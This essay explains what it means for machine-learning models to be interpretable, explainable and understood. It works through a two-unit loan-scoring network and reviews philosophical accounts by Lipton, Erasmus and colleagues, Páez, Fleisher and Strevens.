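# What it means for a machine-learning model to be interpretable

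## Explaining, interpreting and understanding, with a worked example

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the extent to which people can make sense of how a trained model works or why it produces its outputs. Researchers, lawmakers and philosophers also ask for models that someone can explain and models that people understand. Many writers treat these three requirements as one. Others distinguish them, but in different ways, so two writers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is interpretable.

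Roughly, an explanation is an account of why or how the program produced an output. An interpretation puts the program, or an explanation of it, into terms that mean something to a person. Understanding is a person's grasp of how or why the program works, which they usually show by what they can then do.

### Models, networks, weights and black boxes

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a decision. Programmers can write its rules themselves, but most current AI models learn their behaviour from examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

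A neural network is a model made of many simple numerical units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that is small by present standards, has 62 million of them, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

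Engineers therefore know how a model was trained but not what the training produced. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot make sense of what happens in between. Sometimes this is because a company keeps the weights secret, but more often the weights are available and people still cannot make sense of the model. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists may know every parameter of a large network and still be unable to match the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare the situation to a random-number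 generator on a computer, whose output anyone could predict in principle by tracing its steps, though nobody can do so in practice.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed some of the earliest neural networks, writing each connection by hand so that the network computed a logical function. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) recall that people could read those weights and see how the networks worked, and that the move to today's massive trained networks sacrificed this transparency for performance. A hand-written network is still the easiest place to see what explaining, interpreting and understanding each involve.

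### The loan network

Suppose a bank scores applications with a network of two units. The inputs are an applicant's income I and debt D, both in thousands. The network computes:

- unit one = max(0, I − D)
- unit two = max(0, I − D − 10)
- score = unit one − unit two

Here max(0, x) means x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise. The bank approves any application that scores at least 10. Both units give income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, and unit two also adds a constant of −10. The score gives unit one a weight of 1 and unit two a weight of −1.

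Take an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 35. Unit one comes to 42 − 35 = 7. The sum in unit two is 42 − 35 − 10 = −3, which becomes 0. The score is 7 − 0 = 7, and the bank refuses her. The same steps give these results for her and for some other cases:

| Income | Debt | Unit one | Unit two | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35 | 7 | 0 | 7 | refusal |
| 42 | 32 | 10 | 0 | 10 | approval |
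| 42 | 31 | 11 | 1 | 10 | approval |
| 90 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 10 | approval |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refusal |

The score depends on the surplus, s, which is income minus debt, and it never exceeds 10. If s is zero or negative, both units are 0 and so is the score. If s is between 0 and 10, unit two is still 0 and the score equals s. If s is above 10, unit two subtracts s − 10, which leaves a score of s − (s − 10) = 10. Because the bank's approval mark is also 10, unit two never changes a decision. Without it, applicants with a surplus above 10 would score higher, but the bank would approve and refuse the same people.

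Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused her. A clerk could recite the arithmetic: 7, then 0, then 7, which is below 10. This explains the refusal, and every step is included and true, but it gives her no idea what the steps mean.

She can learn that from the sentence "Income must exceed debt by at least 10." The sentence interprets the arithmetic because it puts the calculation into terms that a borrower already uses. By the algebra above, it also holds for every applicant. But it leaves out some detail, so nobody could work out from it that the network has a second unit or that its scores have a ceiling.

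A person who understands the network can also say what would have to change for approval. Cutting the debt to 31 would be enough (units 11 and 1, score 10), and so would cutting it to 32. Raising income by 3 would also work, but raising income and debt by the same amount would have no effect. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested testing people in this way, by giving them an input, an output and an explanation and asking what they would change to get a different output.

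A person can have one of these without the others. A clerk with a calculator can produce the arithmetic for any applicant but have no advice to give. A customer can repeat the bank's rule from a leaflet without connecting it to her own debt. A broker who has sent in hundreds of applications may predict every decision without having seen the model's weights. With a model this small, though, it is easy to get from one to another, and most people who read the arithmetic will find the rule within a minute.

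The gaps can be wide in larger networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the complete weights of small image-processing networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Its local arithmetic was accurate, but its explanations of what a network was for tended to follow a familiar template rather than what the weights supported. In one illustration, it interpreted a patch of forest from a satellite image as a frog. A model can therefore calculate correctly from a network's complete weights and still misinterpret the network. This is not a fixed limit of such systems. The paper also reports that the model recovered some genuine structure from the weights, and it discusses a report by Takehi and colleagues in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly named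 the game that a small network had learned to play.

### How researchers define the words

Complaints about the vocabulary are about as old as the current wave of research. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the word had no clear definition, and the literature suggested the latter. Interpretability was "not a monolithic concept". Some papers used the word for transparency, where a person can see how the model works, and others for post-hoc explanation, where someone extracts useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Examples of post-hoc explanations include a sentence justifying the model's output and a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most affected it.

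Something can be interpretable in one of these two senses but not the other. People justify their decisions in words, so they are interpretable by the post-hoc standard. But nobody can trace the workings of the brain behind those decisions, so people are black boxes by the standard of transparency.

Lipton distinguishes several forms of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can take an input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A weaker form requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning. The loan network has both forms, since unit one is the surplus and unit two is whatever part of the surplus exceeds 10. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is harder to work through than a compact neural network if it has thousands of inputs. Lipton used the distinction to challenge the common belief that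 simple linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. The credit-scoring company FICO, one of Lipton's examples, gave interpretability as a reason for choosing a linear model. By Lipton's standard, that reason is incomplete until the company says which sense of interpretability it means.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus, and found that many people relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this entirely. People's intuitions about which models they can follow are some evidence of what they can follow, but people cannot use intuition to compare two models that are simple in different ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition depends on the word "explain", and they conceded that explanation still had no formal definition.

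Later authors have filled the gap in incompatible ways. Zhang and colleagues built directly on Doshi-Velez and Kim. Gambhir and colleagues wrote for physicists in June 2026. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposed a general framework for producing explanations in October 2026. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) drew yet another distinction while arguing that the field needs better foundations.

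| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ability to give a person explanations in understandable terms, ideally if-then rules | The same thing |
| Gambhir and colleagues | How well people can grasp or approximate a model's workings (its structure) | How well they can tie those workings to existing knowledge of the subject (its scientific content) |
| Zhong | How far an observer can get a meaningful understanding from a model or an account | Capacity to build an account for someone else and get it across |
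| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Feature of models whose logic is open by design and small enough for people | Work of methods that probe a model after training |

These differences affect how interpretable a particular program is judged to be. The source code of the Linux operating system, for example, is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Zhang and colleagues call it interpretable because it consists of explicit rules in understandable terms, and they say that a model need not be simulatable to qualify. Gambhir and colleagues tie interpretability to how easily a user can compute, approximate or describe a model, and compare it to description length, the length of the shortest full description. By that measure, such a large program must rank low.

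The two papers also classify the heat map differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat it as a tool of explainability, which people turn to when a model is not interpretable by design. Gambhir and colleagues hold that such after-the-fact methods usually provide only interpretability, and that explainability comes only if someone then connects the result to knowledge of the field.

The definitions also disagree about the loan network if the labels "income" and "debt" are replaced with x and y. The formula is as short as before, so little has changed for Gambhir and colleagues, who make interpretability independent of subject knowledge. But the network no longer meets the definition of Zhang and colleagues, which requires terms from the domain of the task, or Lipton's weaker form of transparency, which requires each part to have a meaning. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for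 Simulations* (2026), a survey for engineers, also warns that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee interpretability.

Description length can at least be measured. Mehta and colleagues had AI agents write the weights of small networks by hand, with no training, for 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication. An AI model then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the same model rebuilt the network from only the task and the description. Every rebuilt network answered all the new test examples correctly. This is good evidence that the short descriptions captured what the networks do, but weaker evidence about what a human reader would learn from them, since AI models did both the describing and the rebuilding.

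Once the labels are restored, we can ask why the number is 10, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. Gambhir and colleagues place the start of explainability at this question. If lenders know that borrowers with a comfortable surplus tend to repay, unit one connects to that knowledge, but the particular number may not connect to anything they know. Their example is the formulas astronomers use for the density of dark-matter haloes, the invisible mass around galaxies. Astronomers know how each parameter shapes the curve but not why the curve has that form. In this vocabulary, a letter showing the applicant the full arithmetic would not yet be an explanation.

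Zhong, whose framework opens with a refused loan applicant, would describe the letter differently. A loan officer who reads the network and makes sense of it is interpreting. When the officer then writes to the applicant, that is explaining, and the applicant has to interpret the letter in turn, perhaps not as the officer intended. Interpretability here depends on the observer, so "is the loan network interpretable?" can only be answered for a particular observer. Zhong also finds three incompatible positions in earlier work. Some authors hold that an interpretable model is explainable by default, others hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default but not the reverse, and the rest use the words as synonyms.

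*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. Moshkovitz and colleagues had an AI model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explaining models, all from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and only 11 per cent formally defined what explaining was supposed to achieve. The figures are approximate, since a hand check of 25 answers agreed with the AI model 88 per cent of the time, but the gap between 77 and 11 is too wide for that to matter. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

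### Six views and three questions

Agreeing on definitions would help readers, but it would not end the dispute, because people also disagree about what they should want from a model. Beisbart and Räz see no settled distinction between interpretability and explainability among computer scientists or philosophers, and they remark that the labels are not what matters in the end.

On one view, explanation comes first, and interpretation is a way of making an explanation easier to grasp. Beisbart and Räz lean towards starting from understanding and judging explanation and interpretation by how much they contribute to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim take a more experimental approach and treat interpretability as something to test, often by giving people tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts and steps that cause a network's behaviour, and regard these causes as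 the real explanation. On a view drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, nobody can list in advance the cases to which "interpretable" will apply. On the last view, researchers should stop defining the word and name the purpose directly, such as catching discrimination in lending.

Three questions divide these views, and all of them already arise for the loan network.

More than one interpretation can fit the same network. "Income must exceed debt by at least 10" matches every decision the bank makes, and so does "the network measures the surplus, caps it at 10 and checks whether it has reached the cap". If the output is taken to be the decision, both are behaviourally faithful, meaning that they give the same outputs as the model. Only the second comes close to being mechanistically faithful, meaning that it matches the steps inside the model. Researchers disagree about whether this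 makes it the correct interpretation or just a more detailed one.

It is unclear whether a person who has an explanation also understands the model. The clerk with the calculator has a true and complete account of each refusal but cannot tell the applicant what to do about it. The clerk may only lack practice, or understanding may differ in kind from having an explanation, in which case more detail would not provide it.

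"Interpretable" is a vague word, so it may be hard to say whether a model qualifies. People can easily follow two units but not 62 million parameters. Yet if we added units to the loan network one at a time, no single addition would seem to make it uninterpretable. Laws and official standards use this word and related ones, so somebody may have to decide whether a network from the middle of that series qualifies.

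## The view that explanation comes first

Adding units to the loan network would eventually make it hard to follow, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that it would never make the network less explainable. In their view, networks of every size already have explanations, of the same kinds that scientists give for magnets and proteins, but people often cannot understand them. For Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, interpreting means turning an explanation people cannot follow into one they can, so the explanation has to exist first.

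Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reject an argument that is common in medical AI, and they think its mistake is the claim that complex networks are less explainable. The argument is that hard diagnoses need complex networks, such networks are less explainable, and doctors cannot judge whether to trust a system without an explanation of what it does. It seems to follow that the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether to trust it, which is odd because accuracy ought to count in favour of trust.

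### Four models of explanation

Philosophers of science usually describe an explanation as having a thing to be explained, something that explains it, and a link between the two. The four models of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues use differ mainly in the link.

In the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a deduction. The event must follow logically from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, a gas's expansion can be explained by the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, together with the fact that this gas was heated under constant pressure.

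Hempel added the inductive-statistical model for laws that give only probabilities. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and a patient with the infection took it, then on this model those facts explain her recovery by making it likely.

In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model (1984), an explanation is a causal history rather than an argument. Explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where those processes changed one another, as when two billiard balls collide.

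The new mechanist model came later and draws heavily on biology. In this model, an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, from the starting conditions to the end, with no gaps. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, by showing how ribosomes and other molecules bind, move and release a protein.

The loan network fits the deductive-nomological model most easily. The scoring formula and the approval mark serve as the law, the applicant's income of 42 and debt of 35 are the particular facts, and the refusal follows.

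### Why added complexity does not remove an explanation

Suppose an outcome x follows from a law L and some facts E. If we replace L with a set of more detailed laws that together entail L, x still follows, because the new laws entail L, and L and E entail x. The new argument is longer and harder to read, but it is still a valid deduction from laws, so it still counts as an explanation under the deductive-nomological model. The same is true if we replace E with more exact facts, provided the laws and facts still entail x.

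We can do this to the loan network by replacing unit one with a thousand identical units, each of which adds a thousandth of its value to the score. No applicant's score changes. For the applicant with a surplus of 7, the arithmetic now includes a thousand units that each equal 7, and her refusal still follows from it.

Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument for the other models. More detail about a causal history adds processes and interactions, and more detail about a mechanism adds parts and activities, but they write that "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less".

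The inductive-statistical case is weaker. A new fact can change the probability. For example, the patient may turn out to have a penicillin-resistant strain, which makes her recovery unlikely. They answer that the explanation gets worse but remains an inference of the same kind. But they also report Hempel's requirement that the premises make the outcome probable. By that rule, the extra fact leaves no explanation of the recovery.

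The thesis concerns only whether something is an explanation, and they readily admit that complexity can make an explanation a bad one. Drawing on recent philosophy, they hold that a person who understands something must have an explanation of it and also meet some further condition that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. This is why they say "you can explain things you cannot understand". Complexity can therefore prevent understanding, since one reader may grasp a thousand-unit calculation that another cannot.

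### The breast-density classifier

Their main example is a working medical system. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer, and radiologists use mammograms to grade density into four categories. *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* (Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to do this grading. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design for image recognition. The first 17 layers are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters across the image, and the last combines the results into a probability for each category.

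The researchers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,677 others, all from a group of 39,272 women. Erasmus and colleagues report that on the test images the network chose the same category as the radiologist 77 per cent of the time, and agreed on dense or non-dense 87 per cent of the time. In routine use at the hospital, where eight radiologists reviewed 10,763 mammograms, agreement rose to 90 per cent on the category and 94 per cent on dense or non-dense. Agreement may have risen because the radiologists were reviewing images the network had already assessed and deferred to it, rather than because the network did better.

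All four models apply to this network, according to Erasmus and colleagues:

| Model | What it explains | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Why this image came out as, say, dense | Every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Why the network is usually right | The training procedure and the training data |
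| Causal-mechanical | Why this image came out as dense | The signals that pass between units and layers |
| New mechanist | Why this image came out as dense | The units and layers, and what each does between input and output |

Mechanists could go further down, to the computer's circuits. They see no need to, because mechanistic explanations normally stop at the level that a field treats as unproblematic, which for machine learning is the network.

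### Interpretation as a step from one explanation to another

They define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". Interpreting an explanation produces another explanation, and interpretability is the ability to provide that second explanation. Zerilli (2022) also treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not systems. On this definition, the clerk's arithmetic and the rule "Income must exceed debt by at least 10" both explain the refusal, and the rule is an interpretation of the arithmetic.

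Erasmus and colleagues sort interpretations by three pairs of terms.

A partial interpretation leaves the thing being explained unchanged. Replacing the arithmetic with the rule is partial, since both explain the same refusal. Finding a shorter deduction from the same formula is also partial. For example, unit two can only lower a score, and unit one is 7, which is already below 10, so there is no need to work out unit two. A total interpretation changes every part, including the thing being explained. If an engineer has an account of why the pair x = 42, y = 35 fell below the mark, replacing x with "income" and y with "debt" throughout gives an account of why a woman who earns 42 and owes 35 did not get a loan. Because a total interpretation explains something new, somebody also has to show that understanding the new thing helps us understand the old one.

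Explanations can be global or local. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains only some of the things the other explains. "The score equals the surplus" is true of applicants whose surplus is between 0 and 10, so it is local relative to an account of every applicant's score. An account of one such applicant's score is even more local. Widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP work locally by building a simple model of how a network behaves around a particular input.

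An interpretation can be **approximative** or **isomorphic**. An approximative interpretation replaces the network with something simpler whose outputs are close to the network's. For the loan network, this could be a rule with two branches that gives a score of 10 if the surplus is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The rule gets every decision right but gives our applicant a score of 0 when her real score is 7. An isomorphic interpretation translates the network exactly into another form. A rule with three branches, which gives 0, the surplus itself or 10 depending on the size of the surplus, is isomorphic because it matches the network for every applicant. It is behaviourally faithful, though nothing in it corresponds to the subtraction of unit two. Exact translations can help because people may understand one form but not another, just as they may understand a sentence in only one of two languages.

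The typology covers much of what researchers do and explains how a model can be explainable and still need interpreting. But it doesn't determine when an interpretation has succeeded. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that determining this requires first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding, and they leave that choice to others.

### Is a full list of weights an explanation?

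Philosophers mostly agree that a set of true statements can fail to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes a species accurately without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does. A file of weights seems similar, in that it describes a model accurately without explaining its output. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this because their explanation also includes the input and a derivation of the output, but then the derivation must be what makes it an explanation.

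A derivation can fail at this too. All table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water; a witch touched this salt; so it dissolved. The deduction is sound, but most people would say that it explains nothing, because the wand made no difference. Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant premises make a deductive-nomological explanation worse but don't stop it from being an explanation, and that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. The loan network is a small counterexample to the second claim. Unit two never changes a decision, so a derivation of the refusal that includes unit two contains an irrelevant step. A large network could have many such parts, and a list of its weights does not show which they are.

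A detailed explanation can also leave out something that matters. Suppose someone explained the final pressure of a gas by tracing each of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would omit the fact that a great many other paths would have led to the same pressure. The omission is a fault in the explanation, however clever the reader. A model's weights are more informative than molecular paths because they determine what would happen to every other applicant, but somebody still has to work that out, as the arithmetic for one applicant does not include it.

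The complexity thesis also depends on which models of explanation one considers. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts the thesis for all four models but adds a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist model, on which it fails. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws cover planets, projectiles and tides. The breast-density network's derivations, by contrast, need a huge number of weights as premises and yield conclusions only about breast images.

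In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that a derivation which unifies little is still an explanation, though a poor one. They add that unification applies to whole theories, and that AI research has some unification because researchers apply the same training methods and architectures to many tasks. The second point is fair, but the first fits badly with Kitcher's use of unification to show why calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow does not explain the height. If derivations that unify little are still explanations, the calculation does explain the height, though poorly.

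### The pragmatist objection

Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein developed pragmatic theories of explanation in the early 1980s. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a question that someone asks in a context, and the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and which kinds of answer are relevant. An applicant might ask why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it requires a surplus of 10 when another bank requires 5. The weights help answer only the first question. Pragmatists conclude that whether something is an explanation depends on who wants it and why. In the version that Erasmus and colleagues consider, a derivation is not an explanation if its audience gains no understanding from it.

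They give three replies. First, philosophers already accept several kinds of explanation, so anyone explaining a network can choose the model of explanation that suits the purpose, and context enters through that choice. Second, the four models share a structure that is useful for defining interpretation, and pragmatists add to this structure without disputing it. Third, and most important, explanation must be kept separate from understanding, because otherwise nobody can see that complexity harms only understanding. They argue that understanding requires an explanation, but this does not mean that every explanation brings understanding.

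That last step is valid, but it does not refute the pragmatist, who can agree that understanding requires an explanation and still insist, on other grounds, that an explanation must be intelligible to its audience. A choice between four models also does not help an applicant who can follow none of them.

Kitcher and Salmon, however, objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's pragmatic account puts no limit on what may count as relevant, so the positions of the stars could explain the time of someone's death. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out astrology, but then science determines what is relevant much more than the questioner's interests do.

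Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a middle position. Citing the whole model, its training process and its training data could in principle answer the question of why a model gave some output, but Räz denies that this is an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. Räz also denies that an individual's mood decides what counts as an explanation. An explanation must have a basis in fact, and people must be able to grasp it, at least with training or guidance. These two requirements are in tension. This position seems closer to how people use the word "explanation" than either extreme, but it means giving up the complexity thesis, since enough added detail will put any account beyond anyone's grasp.

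### Páez's case against the four models

In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Páez argues that none of the four models applies to deep networks. Páez calls the claim that such networks are explainable either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means the causes or states that produced an output, known or unknown, because every output has some, but false if it means that someone can always give a true account of those causes or states. Erasmus and colleagues had already set aside the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for that, so the dispute is about the second reading.

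Páez first objects to the deductive-nomological model because Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a trained network is a collection of particular facts about the weights of one artefact. This may be right about Hempel, but it damages the model less than it seems to. The loan formula covers every possible applicant, and Páez compares networks to laws of nature for this reason elsewhere in the same chapter. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a law, and many generalisations in biology and economics seem to explain things even though they are narrow and have exceptions. The refusal follows from the formula even if the formula is not a law, though the derivation may then need another name.

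Páez also argues that nobody can check whether an account of the weights is true. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so the network is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one setting. This is a problem for an outsider who sees only the bank's decisions and could not tell the original loan network from the version with a thousand copies of unit one, but the bank can open the file and read the weights.

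The objection to the inductive-statistical model is much harder to answer. Hempel's model explains individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's overall accuracy. They also propose treating details of the training process as statistical laws, though Páez notes that they never show how this would work. Saying that a reliable network probably classified an image correctly only repeats that the network is reliable.

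Against the two causal models, Páez argues that a network is a mathematical object, so talk of signals passing between units is only an analogy. The circuits underneath are physical, but nobody can match them step by step to the mathematics. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* similarly notes that philosophers developed these accounts mainly for concrete phenomena. But a network running on a computer is also concrete. If an engineer overwrote the stored value of unit one with 10 while the program was scoring our applicant, the bank would approve her. It is natural to call this causal, since changing one thing changes another. Páez suggests that a theory based on this sense of causation would have served Erasmus and colleagues better, but they don't adopt one because they think it brings in pragmatic requirements.

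Páez also identifies a difficulty in their account of interpretation. They hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, but an approximative interpretation is false in places. The two-branch rule, for example, gives our applicant a score of 0 when her score is 7. By their own standard, the rule should not count as an explanation of her score, although they define interpretation as a step that ends in an explanation. They could limit the claim to the decisions, which the rule gets right. But for a large network it may be hard to say where the approximation holds, and unless that is known, the result is at best a useful falsehood. Páez accepts useful falsehoods and proposes to drop the word "explanation" and aim directly for understanding.

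### What becomes of the trade-off

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the breast-density network is as explainable as the loan network. On their view, greater accuracy may make a model's explanation harder to understand, but it does not make the model less explainable. This answers the argument that accurate systems must be untrustworthy because they have no explanation. But a loan applicant who asks for an explanation usually wants to understand why she was refused, and their view does not make the explanation any easier for her to understand. If a law required an explanation but did not require that anyone could understand it, the bank could comply by sending her the arithmetic, and a hospital could comply with a derivation too long to read in a lifetime.

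The renamed trade-off appears in distillation, where researchers train a simple model to copy a complex one. The simple model is often a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of branching questions. A tree can copy a network as closely as one likes, but close copies of useful networks tend to be very large, as Erasmus and colleagues note. Cutting the tree down makes it easier to read but less like the network, whose diagnoses stay the same. Erasmus and colleagues would therefore keep complex networks and produce different interpretations for engineers, doctors and patients, instead of restricting everyone to simple models.

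Whether simple models predict worse than complex ones depends on the data. Räz cites results suggesting that interpretable models can perform about as well as black boxes on tabular data, where each column has a plain meaning, and concludes that people should prefer interpretable models in such cases. Loan applications are tabular data, so a bank that defended an opaque model on grounds of accuracy would have a weaker case than a hospital that used one to read mammograms, which are images.

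## The view that understanding comes first

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a bank has explained a refusal once it sends the applicant the full arithmetic, whether or not she can follow it. The philosophers Andrés Páez and Will Fleisher start from the applicant instead. They argue that people ask for explanations because they want to understand something, so nobody can judge whether an explanation has worked without knowing what understanding is and who needs it.

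Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. A model is interpretable, or "transparent", to a person if and only if that person can understand it well enough. A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with an explanation tool whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision. Fleisher is concerned with developers and the companies that use the model, but most of all with the people its decisions affect.

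One network can therefore be interpretable to the bank's engineer but not to its customers. The definitions also group together a company's secrecy, a customer's lack of training, and a network's being too large even for experts, since each stops somebody from understanding. Read literally, though, the definitions have the odd result that the loan network is unexplainable until someone attaches an explanation tool to it, even though hardly anyone would need one.

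Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives three reasons to aim for understanding directly. First, philosophers traditionally require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque network, whereas understanding may tolerate some falsehood. Second, audiences differ. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never become a computer scientist, so the account has to suit what that person already knows. Third, an explanation does not produce trust by itself, because two people with the same information may have different amounts to lose by relying on the model. Most of the argument over this view is about the claim about truth.

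### An old contrast

In the nineteenth century, the German historian Johann Gustav Droysen used the contrast between understanding and explaining to separate history from natural science, and the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey extended it to the human sciences in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Dilthey thought we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps to realise that person's basic values. The loan network has no values, so nobody can understand it in this sense. Páez and Fleisher draw on a later and more modest idea, that understanding is a goal with its own standards.

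Hempel had resisted that idea. He kept the quality of an explanation separate from its effect on an audience, because a bad explanation can satisfy people and a good one can fail to. Henk de Regt later answered this worry by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, since someone can feel that they understand something and be wrong.

Given that distinction, some philosophers use understanding to test theories of explanation. If an account meets all of a theory's conditions but brings no understanding, they conclude that the theory has left something out. Bradford Skow objects that people can know a correct explanation without understanding what it explains. For example, someone may know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but not know how acid turns it red. The fault may then lie in how the person has grasped the explanation, and philosophers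 who put understanding first have to say what is missing.

### What grasping adds to knowing

Philosophers usually say that the person has failed to grasp the explanation, and then disagree about what grasping is.

Stephen Grimm connects understanding to what-if questions. People grasp how a system works when they can anticipate whether and how a change in one part would affect the others. A loan applicant who has memorised "Income must exceed debt by at least 10" knows the rule. If her surplus is 7, she grasps the rule when she can also see that a pay rise of 2 would not be enough and that paying off 3 of her debt would. Alison Hills sets a longer test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists its six abilities, which include following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. On Fleisher's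 similar account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use the causal information it contains.

Some philosophers doubt that grasping is anything special. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are ordinary. Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks this being would understand everything, and concludes that using one's knowledge is not necessary for understanding. The example does little to settle the question, because someone who already believes that understanding takes more than knowing facts will not accept it.

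Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, keeps the idea, rooted in American pragmatism and the later Wittgenstein, that grasping is an ability, but reduces it to recognition. To grasp a property is to be able to pick out its instances, and the grasp improves with accuracy and with the variety of cases. Strevens describes a physics student working on a block that slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, so its sideways movement must come from the slope, which pushes back at right angles to its surface. The student has practised this example, draws the arrow for the slope's push correctly, and knows why the block moves this way. But the student cannot say where such forces act in an unfamiliar arrangement, and Strevens concludes that the student has little grasp of them.

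On this account, a person can grasp something without being able to do much with it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can tell which numbers are prime, but probably cannot prove anything about them. Strevens counts this as a firm grasp, but only a first step towards understanding.

Grimm's and Strevens's accounts differ on the clerk with the calculator. The clerk can work out any applicant's surplus, so by Strevens's standard the clerk grasps that property well. By Grimm's standard, the answer depends on whether recalculating counts as anticipating. The clerk can check any change an applicant proposes but does not know which changes to suggest. Since applicants mostly want suggestions, Grimm's test is closer to what they need. Strevens's test is more useful for an engineer who claims that a unit in a large network detects, say, snow. The engineer should be able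 to tell which new pictures will activate the unit.

### Understanding one decision and understanding the model

Applicants want to understand why the bank refused them. An engineer or a regulator may want to understand the whole network. Philosophers call this objectual understanding because its object is a subject or system rather than a single fact.

Páez argues that understanding why something happened depends on understanding the system behind it. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but may have no idea how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. Working that out requires some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding why something happened is a local form of understanding a system, and that people cannot understand a model's decision without some understanding of the model.

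Páez is therefore doubtful about tools that only show which inputs go with which outputs. These tools provide functional understanding, a grasp of what a thing is for and how it responds. The owner of an alarm clock has this kind of understanding if she knows that it beeps because she set it for seven, even if she knows nothing about its circuit.

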